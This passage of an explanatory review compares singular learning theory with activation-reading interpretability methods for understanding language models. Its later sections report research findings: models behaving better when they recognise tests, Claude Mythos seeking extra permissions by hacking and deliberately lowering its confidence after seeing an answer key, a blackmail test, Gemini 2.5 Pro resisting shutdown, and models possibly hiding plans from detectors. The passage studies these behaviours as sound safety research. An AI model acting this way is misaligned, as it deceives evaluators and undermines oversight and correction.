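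The experiments did not test classical influence functions, which would have been the most informative comparison. Other researchers have already used influence functions to remove harmful preference pairs. Rosser and colleagues have also used them to work backwards from a chosen change in behaviour to the training data, as patterning does. They edited a small share of a model's training documents to produce that change after retraining.

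The sampler settings make this omission more important. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, so the distance term outweighed the loss except in directions where the curvature was above about 167. In the other directions, the sampled weights were close to Gaussian noise. If the losses are also close to linear over the sampled region, the susceptibility is roughly proportional to the dot product of the loss gradient on a training pair and the loss gradient on the benchmark, which requires no sampling to calculate. This approximation may be poor in a network with nine billion weights, but if reweighting by gradients worked equally well, the experiment would offer little support for singular learning theory in particular.

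Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula gave them only a direction for the change. Taken literally, it predicts that at the strength they used, the Hard loss would fall by about 2, which is roughly the size of the loss itself.

#### Were the target and the test separate?

Wang and colleagues used the same RM-Bench comparisons to choose the training weights and to measure the improvement. The risk of fitting the weights to individual prompts is limited because the three-observable target uses only three average losses. But some of the gain could still be specific to the benchmark's prompts or its way of rewriting answers. They could have checked by computing the weights from half the prompts and testing on the other half. The transfer experiments cannot rule this out because they also use RM-Bench.

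RewardBench 2 has different prompts, but the researchers looked at its results when choosing the target and the strength, so the small loss measured there may also be a slight underestimate. A gentler version of the three-observable target gained 9.2 points on Hard with almost no change on RewardBench 2, which suggests that a developer can reduce the bias without lowering the score on that benchmark much. Neither result shows that the bias would shrink on a style test that wasn't used to design the intervention.

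## Checks against mechanisms known by other means

Retraining shows whether a change in the data has the predicted effect on behaviour. But reweighting the data can have that effect for simpler reasons, even if the geometry of the loss landscape around a network doesn't reflect how the network works. Researchers can test the link between geometry and mechanism more directly on systems whose workings they already know, either because they built them or because they analysed them with other tools.

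### Programs as points in a landscape

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads a tape one symbol at a time. For each symbol and internal state, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. Such programs are discrete, so a posterior has no nearby settings to spread over. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, solve this by turning each table entry into a probability distribution. A universal machine, which runs other machines from a written description, looks up entries as needed and sometimes misreads them. Ordinary programs are then the corners of a continuous space, and the other points are noisy versions of them.

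Near a correct program, the loss behaves like H, the average squared probability of a wrong answer. Let wᵢ be the chance of misreading entry i, and let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that entry spoils the answer to input x. To leading order,

H ≈ average over x of ( Σᵢ gᵢ(x)·wᵢ )².

Suppose that misreading entry 1 spoils the answer in one way on half of the inputs, and misreading entry 2 spoils it in one way on the other half. Then H is about (w₁² + w₂²)/2, which has no cross term. If both entries matter on the same half, H is about (w₁ + w₂)²/2. The curvature of the loss therefore reflects which parts of the program matter on the same inputs.

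Higher-order terms depend on combinations of errors. A program that recovers from any single misreading has gᵢ = 0 for every entry. A wrong answer then requires at least two misreadings, so its probability grows as the square of the error rates and H grows as their fourth power. With d error rates, the learning coefficient λ is at most d/4, compared with d/2 for a regular model. Murfet and Troiani derive upper bounds of this kind for programs with error correction.

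Two programs that always give the same answers can therefore have different coefficients, and a Bayesian learner can prefer one over the other. This also supports Skalse's point about simplicity, because a low coefficient here means a program tolerates errors, which is different from having a short description. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that nobody has a general definition of a program's internal structure, so they can only use examples to argue that the geometry reflects it.

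### Susceptibilities of 38,019 small machines

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether susceptibilities reveal structure in machines that can be inspected completely. Each machine reads a string made only of A's and B's, or only of 0's and 1's, and must accept it if it contains an A or a 0. The machine moves from left to right without writing. It has a starting state, two intermediate states, an accepting state and a rejecting state.

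This leaves 15 rules to choose, one for each combination of five symbols (including the blank) and three non-final states. Of the roughly 30.5 billion possible machines, 18,980,499 classify all 28 strings of up to three symbols correctly within five steps. Many of these differ only in rules they never use on those strings. Treating such machines as the same leaves 38,019 distinct machines.

The researchers treated each rule as a component and measured its susceptibility to each string, which gave every machine a 28 × 15 matrix. They proved two theorems about these matrices.

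The first concerns machines in which accepted and rejected strings pass through separate intermediate states. Take an accepted string x and a rule C that only rejected strings use. Changing C alone cannot affect the answer to x. If φ is the extra loss from changing C and h is the probability of a wrong answer on x, the susceptibility reduces to

χ = ⟨φ⟩·⟨h²⟩ + Cov[φ, H].

The first term is a number that depends on the rule times a number that depends on the string, and the second depends only on the rule. Each term adds at most 1 to the rank, so this part of the matrix has rank at most 2, however many strings and rules it includes.

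The second theorem concerns symmetry. Some machines stay the same when A is exchanged with 0 and B with 1, in some cases along with the two intermediate states. The susceptibility matrix of such a machine must also stay the same when the corresponding rows and columns are exchanged.

The estimates agreed with both theorems. In one machine with separate paths, the two relevant parts of the matrix had ranks 1 and 2, while in a machine with mixed paths they had ranks 4 and 5. In five example machines, the departure from symmetry, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.005 and 0.040 where the machine had the symmetry and between 0.19 and 0.30 where it didn't.

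They also found, though they had not proved it, that among all 38,019 machines, every machine without separate paths broke the rank limit for every division of its states into an accepting and a rejecting group. A researcher who saw only the matrices could therefore have identified which machines had separate paths. The exact division is harder to recover. One machine met the rank limit for a division that its paths did not respect, although its paths were separate under another division.

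This is the cleanest evidence that susceptibilities can reflect how a program works and not just what it answers, since all the machines give the same answers on the test strings. The structure is coarse, though, and it would be easier to find by running each machine on the 28 strings and recording the states it visits, which is equivalent to reading a network's activations. The rank theorem also depends only on which rules each string uses, and its proof would still work if the model were regular. However, Snikkers and colleagues give a separate, minimal example in which susceptibilities detect a source of error that the Hessian misses.

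Neural networks with built-in mechanisms allow a similar check. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, trained a small network to compress five features into two hidden units and reconstruct them. They computed the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the distance between each output and another output chosen at random, then looked for a few directions in weight space that could rebuild these gradients. They found five directions, each of which handled one feature, although the gradient reconstruction had an error of 19%. They cite SLT as motivation but use only gradients, without a posterior or sampling. First derivatives at the trained weights are enough to separate the mechanisms, at least in networks this simple.

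### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

No one designed the mechanisms in a language model, so researchers have to find them by experiment before they can compare them with the geometry. Ji and colleagues did this for bracket matching in Pythia-1B. The model is given a string such as "( [ ] (", with up to four kinds of bracket, and has to predict the right closing bracket whenever one comes next. The standard algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and closes the most recent one.

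The finished model ranks the correct bracket first among all tokens 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

Using ablation, probes and related tools, but no measurements of geometry, Ji and colleagues assigned 26 components to five stages:

| Stage | Components (layers numbered from 0 to 15) |
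|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | The MLP and all eight heads in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | The MLPs in layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read which type has to close | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | The MLP in layer 11 |
| Adjust the final prediction | The MLPs in layers 13 to 15 |

They tested this account on new strings. Removing the 24 directions that represent the stack from the outputs of the second-stage components cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The account is incomplete, because keeping only the directions they had identified preserved about 76% of the model's preference for the correct bracket over an incorrect one. It can still serve as a reference for checking SLT, because it is detailed and was obtained without SLT.

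### How well the geometry matched

Ji and colleagues then perturbed each of the model's 144 components separately at all 154 checkpoints. They measured how far the perturbed model's predictions moved from those of the unperturbed model, rather than the loss on the correct answers. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this measure, so slopes in the training loss cannot distort the result.

The table gives the correlations between two rankings of the components at the final checkpoint, one by estimated learning coefficient and the other by how much the predictions change when a component's output is replaced with zero.

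| | Synthetic brackets | Brackets in natural text |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 components | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| The 128 attention heads | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| All components, with equal noise on every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

On synthetic strings, the components with higher coefficients tended to matter more. The agreement nearly vanished on natural text, but that test used only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 synthetic ones, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text. The correlations also depend on how the noise is scaled. In the first two rows, the noise was proportional to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. Using the same amount of noise everywhere, as in the last row, raised both correlations considerably, and the theory does not determine which choice is right.

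The main measure for the comparison over training was the Fisher trace, which adds up the curvature of the predictions in every direction of a component's weights. The researchers tested whether changes in the trace between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in the effect of ablation, after allowing for changes in the task loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation.

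Much of this reflects changes across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own ablation effect with the median effect of all components, the correlation was almost the same:

| Geometric measure | Correlation with the component's own ablation effect | Correlation with the model's median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
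| Response to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

A rising Fisher trace therefore indicates that components in general are starting to matter more, but gives little information about which ones. The number of constrained directions is more specific, but it worked mainly for components outside the circuit, where the correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit. The researchers attribute this to circuit components growing in importance by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't add to the count.

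The last measure is both accurate and specific, but it is close to being an ablation itself. It measures how sharply the predictions change when a component's output grows or shrinks slightly, and ablation shrinks the same output to zero. The result usefully shows that the effect of a small intervention predicts the effect of a large one, but it provides little evidence about weight-space geometry.

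The geometry would not have revealed the five stages, but the researchers could see a connection once they knew what to look for. They randomly perturbed the weights in one of the heads that read the bracket type, and kept only the part of the resulting change in output that lay in three directions representing the answer. On synthetic strings, that part changed the predictions about two-thirds as much as the full change in output did. But they had found those three directions by interpreting the model's internals.

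### Constraint and importance

Some of the mismatch would remain even with perfect measurements, because the learning coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain a component, while ablation measures how much the output depends on it. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a few small models.

In the first example, the output is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean sθ, where s is a fixed positive number and the trained value of θ is 1. Changing θ raises the loss by s²(θ − 1)²/2, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for every s. Ablating θ by setting it to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.005 if s is 0.1 and 50 if s is 10. The second increase is 10,000 times the first, although λ is the same in both cases.

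Redundancy causes a different problem. Take the output a + b − ab, with both weights trained to 1. If either weight stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the other is. Each weight on its own therefore looks free, with λ = 0, and ablating either one has no effect. Setting both to zero changes the output from 1 to 0. Varying them together adds a loss proportional to u²v², where u and v are the changes in the two weights, so the joint coefficient is 1/2. Measuring one component at a time, by either method, would miss the role that the two share.

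The eight heads in layer 0 of Pythia-1B behave somewhat like this. At training step 32,000, removing all eight reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, measured as a difference in log-odds. The reductions from removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Over training, the sum of their Fisher traces tracked the sum of the individual effects (0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03). This matters for earlier work on susceptibilities and refined LLCs, which also varied one head at a time. Researchers can perturb groups of heads together, but they have to choose which groups to try.

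Ablation can also miss what a component does. A component might add the same value at a given position in every synthetic string but respond to context in natural text. Replacing its output with the average at that position would then change nothing on the synthetic strings, even though the data constrain its weights. The coefficient would still show that the component is worth investigating, and an intervention on natural text could show what it does. For this reason, Ji and colleagues suggest using the two measurements at different stages of a search.

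### How far the samplers move

To make sure their measurements described the trained model, Ji and colleagues accepted a perturbation only if it barely changed the predictions. The average loss could change by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most two percentage points, and the divergence from the original predictions could not exceed 0.02. No weight matrix could move by more than half its typical size.

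They then ran ordinary SGLD with the standard settings of a widely used SLT library, on five individual components and the full model at four checkpoints. After 160 steps, the weights had typically moved by about three times their own size, or nearly seven times with a larger step size. None of the 48 chains at either step size ended inside the permitted region, and most of the LLC estimates were negative, because the sampler had in effect trained the model further on the test strings.

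Stronger localisation kept the samples close, but holding the movement to 5% of a typical weight required a γ of about 700,000. At that strength the loss had almost no influence on the samples, which were practically the same as plain noise.

Part of this follows from the theory and would affect a perfect sampler too. The average extra loss of the samples is about λ/(nβ), so at the nβ of 636 in these runs, a coefficient λ of 100 gives an extra loss of about 0.16. The permitted divergence is roughly comparable to extra loss here, so any component or model with a coefficient above about 13 would typically exceed it. A larger nβ would allow higher coefficients, but it would also narrow the posterior, which makes sampling harder.

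#### What this means for earlier LLC curves

Ji and colleagues had first used much looser settings for a sweep of every component at every checkpoint. In the full model at the final checkpoint, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.6 during sampling. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

When sampling destroys a model this thoroughly, the LLC estimate can rise simply because the current loss falls. If the sampled loss is always about 10, its gap from the current loss grows from 6 to 8.6 as training reduces the current loss from 4 to 1.4. The estimate grows in proportion, whatever happens to the loss landscape. In the sweep, the full-model estimate had a correlation of about −0.99 with the current loss over the 154 checkpoints. A constant sampled loss explained much less of the variation after step 2,000.

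Published LLC curves do not necessarily have this fault. The samplers evidently worked in deep linear networks, where estimates matched the exact coefficients. Ji and colleagues did not rerun the earlier experiments on small transformers, reinforcement learning agents or other Pythia models. Researchers could rule out the problem by publishing the average loss of the sampled networks alongside each curve.

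The consequences differ among the earlier results. In their rounding experiment, Urdshals and colleagues let the loss rise by 0.5, five times the limit used here, so the match they found with LLC estimates applies at a scale where the predictions have already changed noticeably. The susceptibility clusters in Pythia-14M came from samples with γ = 300, which lets a weight in a flat direction spread by up to about 0.06. In the reward-model experiment, γ was 50,000, which lets it spread by up to about 0.004. Whether either spread is too large depends on the size of the weights, which is easy to check. The researchers confirmed the gains from patterning by retraining, so those gains do not depend on whether the spread was too large, but the explanation of why the reweighting worked might.

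### Does SLT add anything to curvature?

The second challenge from Ji and colleagues is that, close to the trained weights, ordinary curvature explains nearly all of the LLC estimate. They compared the actual change in predictions with a quadratic approximation for the same random perturbations. When the noise was 2.5% of the typical size of the weights, the two differed by a median of 0.04%. At 10% noise they differed by 0.65%, and at 40%, where many samples had left the permitted region, by about 10%.

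If the loss is quadratic, the estimate depends only on the curvatures μᵢ in the different directions:

λ̂ = ½ · Σᵢ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ).

This is the earlier formula for one weight, summed over all directions. It is also half the effective number of well-determined parameters, which David MacKay defined in 1992 without using singular learning theory. A researcher who knows the curvatures can calculate it for any β and γ without sampling, as Ji and colleagues did for every component at every checkpoint.

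With γ fixed, each tenfold increase in nβ multiplied the LLC estimate by about four, even at the highest settings emphasised. If a component had a definite number of constrained directions and no curvature in the rest, the estimate would level off at half that number as nβ grew. Instead, the curvatures fall off gradually, with no gap separating the directions that matter from the rest, much as Vaintrob described for the singular values of trained weight matrices. An LLC estimate for part of a model like Pythia-1B therefore means little without its values of β and γ, and comparisons are safe only when these are the same.

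None of this contradicts Watanabe's theorems. Ji and colleagues prove that λ is exactly half the number of independent constraints on a component when that number is constant in a small neighbourhood. Singular geometry can make λ differ from this value only where the number changes from point to point, as it does where the arms of a cross meet. A few directions of that kind could strongly affect which solution training finds and still barely change an average over millions of directions.

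The researchers looked for information beyond curvature. The first correction to the quadratic approximation grows with the fourth power of the perturbation. It correlated with the measurements from the far-moving SGLD chains (0.50), but not with the importance of individual components. They had more success with pairs of components, for which they measured how changing one alters the network's response to the other. This measure weakly tracked whether ablating both had more or less effect than the separate ablations would suggest. After allowing for curvature, the correlations were 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit on three fresh sets of strings, and about 0.05 for other pairs.

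These results apply most directly to the learning coefficient and may not carry over to the susceptibilities of individual components. Ji and colleagues averaged each perturbation with its opposite, which cancels every term of odd order in the perturbation. The susceptibility of a component's extra loss depends at leading order on third derivatives, so the information Baker and colleagues used to find the induction circuit could be in the terms that this averaging removes.

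Researchers could run a direct test on the bracket circuit by measuring the susceptibilities of all 144 components to individual brackets, using only perturbations that preserve the predictions, and checking whether the components group into the five stages. Repeating the analysis with curvature-matched Gaussian noise, the control missing from the Pythia-14M experiment, would show how much of any grouping depends on the finer shape of the loss landscape.

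## What the approach can and cannot do in place of reading activations

SLT researchers have working methods for finding out why a model learned to misbehave and which training data to change. They have tested these methods on models with up to nine billion weights. To investigate what a model is computing on the current prompt, or whether it is concealing something, developers of the largest models already use methods that read activations. Neither approach can reliably predict how a model will act on unfamiliar inputs.

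### Reading activations in 2026

Astral Codex Ten describes the interpretability methods in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well in tests only because it recognised them as tests. A probe found signs of this recognition 8–17% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding activations, the model cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. The result is hard to interpret because the suppression could have removed nearly all of the recognition or hardly any.

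Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder to study episodes in which the model tried to gain more permissions by hacking the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active in these episodes, but suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because it also relied on them to reject risky actions. Knowing what the features represented was not enough to predict the effect of suppressing them.

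A newer tool, the activation verbaliser, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. In one test, Mythos came across the answer key. The verbaliser's output said the model would give the correct answer but with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious, and Mythos then did that. However, the verbaliser is itself a black box and tends to guess when the activations are unclear.

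#### DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks a measurable task connected to safety and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, drew on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. After researchers subtracted a single vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction.

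The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but was mostly wrong. The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had pointed out that autoencoders missed a lot. Replacing the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction typically reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

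#### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that they misread the evidence. Cammarata helped find one of the original examples, a circuit in an image classifier that seemed to store a car feature in neurons for dogs. A re-examination showed that no later neuron recovered the car feature from those neurons.

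In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated jobs develop in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

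Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) highlights the finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, raised the loss by just 2.9%. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the companies can check whether this holds for their unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

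#### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of spots tested. Interpretability methods can go wrong in a similar way. For example, a probe used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive. Such activations still carry information about the input words, so a probe can learn that "awful" suggests a bad review. Sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal methods have also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

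The paper recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. SLT researchers have done part of this. The loss kernel's map of images had no coherent structure at the start of training, which is reassuring. But the plain-noise control for the clusters in Pythia-14M compared two ways of disturbing the same trained network, so it doesn't show how many clusters an untrained copy would produce.

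### Five questions for a developer or overseer

| Question | Methods from SLT | Methods that read activations |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model learn this? | Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence, up to 9 billion weights; about 2,000 GPU-hours in the largest case | No direct way to name the training examples responsible |
| Which data should change? | Patterning, same size and cost, plus retraining | Indirect, by using internal signals to guide training |
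| What is it computing on this prompt? | Nothing practical | Probes, autoencoders and verbalisers on frontier models; probes cost almost nothing to run |
| Is it concealing something? | Nothing demonstrated | Probes, verbalisers and steering on frontier models, with partial success |
| How will it act on unfamiliar inputs? | Shifting the odds between two known rules in a small bracket classifier | Mixed results |

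A researcher can see when a neuron acquires a new use by following its activations through training, as Cammarata did. To find out which examples caused the change, the researcher still has to vary the training data or estimate the effect of varying it. SLT's main competitors for this task are therefore classical influence functions, which also work backwards from behaviour to data. Until someone compares the two on the same model, a developer has little reason to assume that SLT's use of the posterior gives better answers.

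Patterning has produced a clear result in choosing training data, a reward model with less style bias. Interpretability researchers have also begun to intervene in training, so such work is no longer unique to the SLT programme. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire describe Intentional Design, an approach they have used to reduce hallucinations (confident false statements).

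#### The current prompt

The difference in computation is greatest while a model is running. A probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 10,000 operations per token for a vector of 5,000 activations. Running a model with 32 billion weights takes roughly 64 billion operations per token. A susceptibility for the same token needs the losses of many perturbed models. With 400 perturbed models, this would take about 400 times as much computation as a normal run, and storing them at two bytes per weight would take nearly 26 terabytes.

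Computing the loss also requires a particular next token. During deployment there is no correct next token to compare with, although a researcher could use the model's own output. The resulting number would measure how the prediction responds to changes in the weights or data, but it would not show the intermediate steps that led to the prediction.

The Jacobian lens, another recent method from Anthropic, can reveal some of those steps. It finds a direction for each word by averaging, over many prompts, how changes in the activations affect the model's tendency to say that word. When Claude answers a question about the currency of the country containing the Eiffel Tower, the direction for "France" becomes active, although neither the question nor the answer mentions France. Replacing it with the direction for "China" changes the answer from the euro to the yuan. But these directions account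 for only 6–7% of the variance in the median concept's representation, so the lens misses much of what the model represents.

#### Concealment and unfamiliar inputs

The Jacobian lens also helped in a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail someone. The model never did so, but concepts related to a fake scenario were active, and suppressing them raised the blackmail rate from zero to 7%. This is evidence that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, although suppressing a concept can have other effects. The DeepMind team raises the same problem for the 8% result, since a vector for evaluation awareness might also contain something related to misalignment.

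Training a model until such tools stop raising alarms could be dangerous. The model might stop misbehaving, but it might instead learn to represent the same plan in a form the tools cannot detect. SLT has no equivalent tool. An LLC can show that training changed a model, but not that the model's stated reasons differ from its real ones. Susceptibilities might trace a deceptive answer to the training examples behind it, but someone would first have to recognise the answer as deceptive.

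Sometimes neither approach is needed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down in an experiment, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. After the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Interpretability methods that use model internals would have taken more work.

To predict how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, a researcher has to know which of several possible rules it has learned. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) cites Huang and colleagues' *Internal causal mechanisms robustly predict language model out-of-distribution behaviors*. The finding in that title is more encouraging than DeepMind's experience with autoencoder classifiers. Wang and Murfet used learning coefficients to favour one of two bracket rules, but they already knew both rules and had examples of networks that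 followed each. If nobody has thought of the alternative rule, a researcher can't tell from a low coefficient what the model will do.

### The safety argument for studying data

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their safety argument on how developers align models, or make them try to do what people want. Most alignment methods, from fine-tuning to training on feedback based on a written constitution, work by changing the training data. These methods specify the intended behaviour only indirectly, and training may find a simpler solution that fits the data almost as well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that developers need to understand how data shapes a model's internal structure and how that structure generalises.

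The premise about alignment methods is broadly right. It omits some important safeguards, such as monitoring a deployed model or editing its activations, but these usually supplement training on chosen data. A developer who relied on them alone would still have to explain why the underlying model was safe enough to monitor.

#### When a simpler solution wins

The next step is more ambitious. Suppose that the intended behaviour really does have the lowest possible loss, so that the developer has specified it perfectly. Let a simpler solution have a loss higher by δ and a learning coefficient lower by Δλ. By the free energy formula, the posterior favours the simpler solution as long as

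n / log n < Δλ / δ.

For example, suppose the intended behaviour includes an exception that matters in one training example out of 10,000. A model that ignores the exception has an extra loss of 1 on those examples, so δ is 0.0001. If representing the exception raises the learning coefficient by 10, the posterior favours models without it until n reaches about 1.4 million. If the exception is ten times rarer, the threshold rises to about 17 million.

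In both cases, the data must contain the exception roughly 140 to 170 times before the posterior reflects it. A developer who knows about the exception could add more examples of it. The argument is therefore most worrying for exceptions that nobody thought to include or test. It is also a reason to use tools that identify gaps in the data, if those tools can find such exceptions.

These numbers describe an ideal Bayesian learner, and nobody has measured the learning coefficients of aligned and misaligned solutions in a large language model. The regression experiment is some evidence that SGD can behave similarly. But in that experiment, as in grokking, the simpler solution was the one that generalised, so a preference for simplicity can help alignment as well as harm it.

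Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values have so many exceptions and subtle distinctions that a shortcut will often be simpler than the intended behaviour. This is plausible, but a model trained on human writing may need few new constraints to follow values it can already represent. The relevant measure is therefore how much complexity each solution adds to that model, rather than the length of a full description of human values.

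#### Which structures survive a change of data?

In Filan's 2024 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet suggests that patterns which explain many different examples may become more firmly established in a network than patterns added late in training. Planning and arithmetic are useful almost everywhere, while a rule added during safety training may apply only in a narrow range of situations. If the model is then given data unlike its training data, it might keep its abilities but lose the rule.

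Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some evidence for this concern, from studies in which researchers easily undid safety fine-tuning. Murfet hopes that SLT will eventually provide measures of how well different structures survive a change of data, but in the interview he described this as a motivating story without much support yet. The learning coefficient measures how freely weights can vary on the current data, so it does not show how a structure will change when the data change.

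Even if every earlier step holds, developers may not need this kind of understanding, because they might catch a bad solution through testing and then retrain. The Sonnet 4.5 result weakens this objection, since the original tests found no misalignment. But Anthropic exposed the problem by editing activations, without knowing which data had caused it. The result therefore supports looking beyond ordinary tests more clearly than it supports using SLT to do so.

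#### Models trained by reinforcement learning

The data-shaping argument is harder to apply when a model learns mainly by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The model's own actions then produce much of its training data, so a developer cannot choose that data in advance. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this further challenge, and also warn that agents may develop representations that are harder for people to interpret and may jump to superhuman performance.

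Some of the theory still applies, since the free energy formula has a version for regret. In its second stage, the simulated mouse headed for the corner instead of the cheese, a simple but wrong solution that came before the intended one. This supports the idea that training can favour a misaligned shortcut, although the agent was tiny and further training corrected the mistake.

Susceptibilities could also carry over if the data are taken to be tasks, not the agent's actions. A developer usually controls how often each task appears. Average regret is a weighted average over tasks, so mixing in a fraction h of new tasks changes it from R(w) to R(w) + h·ΔR(w). The earlier derivation then gives

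χ = −Cov[φ, ΔR].

The developer would learn from this which tasks to use more often, but not which individual actions to reward. Estimating it could take a lot of compute, because each perturbed agent has to attempt the tasks. For a language model, that may mean generating long answers many times.

The patterning experiments so far have used supervised training, including the one on a reward model. A better reward model could improve a language model trained with it, but the language model might still learn to exploit any remaining bias. Testing the trained language model would be a much stronger check than measuring the reward model alone.

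### Alternative, complement or foundation?

The main SLT researchers do not argue that their methods should replace mechanistic interpretability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want Bayesian statistics and other mathematical frameworks to provide foundations for it. They describe interpretability as learning to read a model's structure, and patterning as learning to write it. If they are right, the loss landscape would help explain what features and circuits are, why they form and how they affect generalisation.

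*Towards Spectroscopy* takes the more modest view that susceptibility clusters complement sparse autoencoders, and it checks its clusters against autoencoder features. Baker and colleagues checked their results against induction heads, as did Wang and Murfet. These checks strengthen the evidence, but they also show that SLT has so far depended on activation methods to confirm what its measurements mean.

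Ji and colleagues also consider the two approaches complementary. Interpretability researchers usually build their explanations by hand, one task and one checkpoint at a time, while geometric measurements can run automatically on every component throughout training. Researchers could therefore use geometry to guide the search for mechanisms, but the weak component-level agreement in Pythia-1B suggests that it isn't ready to be used this way.

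Automation may also reduce SLT's advantage. Tigges and colleagues use AI agents to describe neurons, then test how well the descriptions predict when the neurons fire. If this works throughout large models, researchers could read many mechanisms at every checkpoint without first using geometry to narrow the search. They would still need another method to link those mechanisms to particular training examples. If neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes, they might also be better components for measuring susceptibilities than whole attention heads.

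Critics doubt the approach's foundation more than its experiments. Vaintrob, in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, likes SLT as a model of Bayesian learning. He compares it to the harmonic oscillator in physics, which describes many systems in a limit that doesn't always apply. He objects when researchers measure an interesting property of a posterior and then assume that a singularity explains it. kh, in *kh's Shortform*, is more pessimistic about the purpose of the work and finds it hard to make learning theory in general relevant to alignment.

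The DeepMind team takes no side on the theory. It would welcome a complicated method from SLT or anywhere else if it verifiably worked better on an important task. This seems the right standard for a developer choosing tools today. The reward-model experiment comes closest to meeting it, although it doesn't show that SLT was necessary. A theoretical foundation can be worth pursuing before it produces the best tool, as long as researchers don't present its promise as evidence that current measurements work.

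### Access, cost and capabilities

An outside auditor who has a model's weights can train a probe on their own examples. SLT methods also need the original training data, or a good substitute. With a poor substitute, the trained weights may no longer lie near a minimum of the loss, in which case the sampler will start by moving toward lower loss. If a company releases its weights but keeps its data secret, outsiders can therefore read activations much more easily than they can trace behaviour to training examples.

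Sampling may be feasible for frontier models. If the compute needed for the reward-model measurement grew in proportion to the number of weights used for each token, a model 100 times larger would need about 200,000 GPU-hours for the same training pairs. A large company could do this occasionally. But those measurements covered only 74,508 pairs, while pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so the company would have to score a sample or use a smaller model as a guide. Measuring components separately, as Wang and Murfet did in their small language model, could take much more compute.

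More compute would not solve every problem. Larger models may need more samples or different settings, and the drift in Pythia-1B shows that a standard sampler can leave the region of interest. The DeepMind team adds that every complicated step brings more settings to choose and more chances for bugs, and that highly complex methods are often impractical in production on frontier models.

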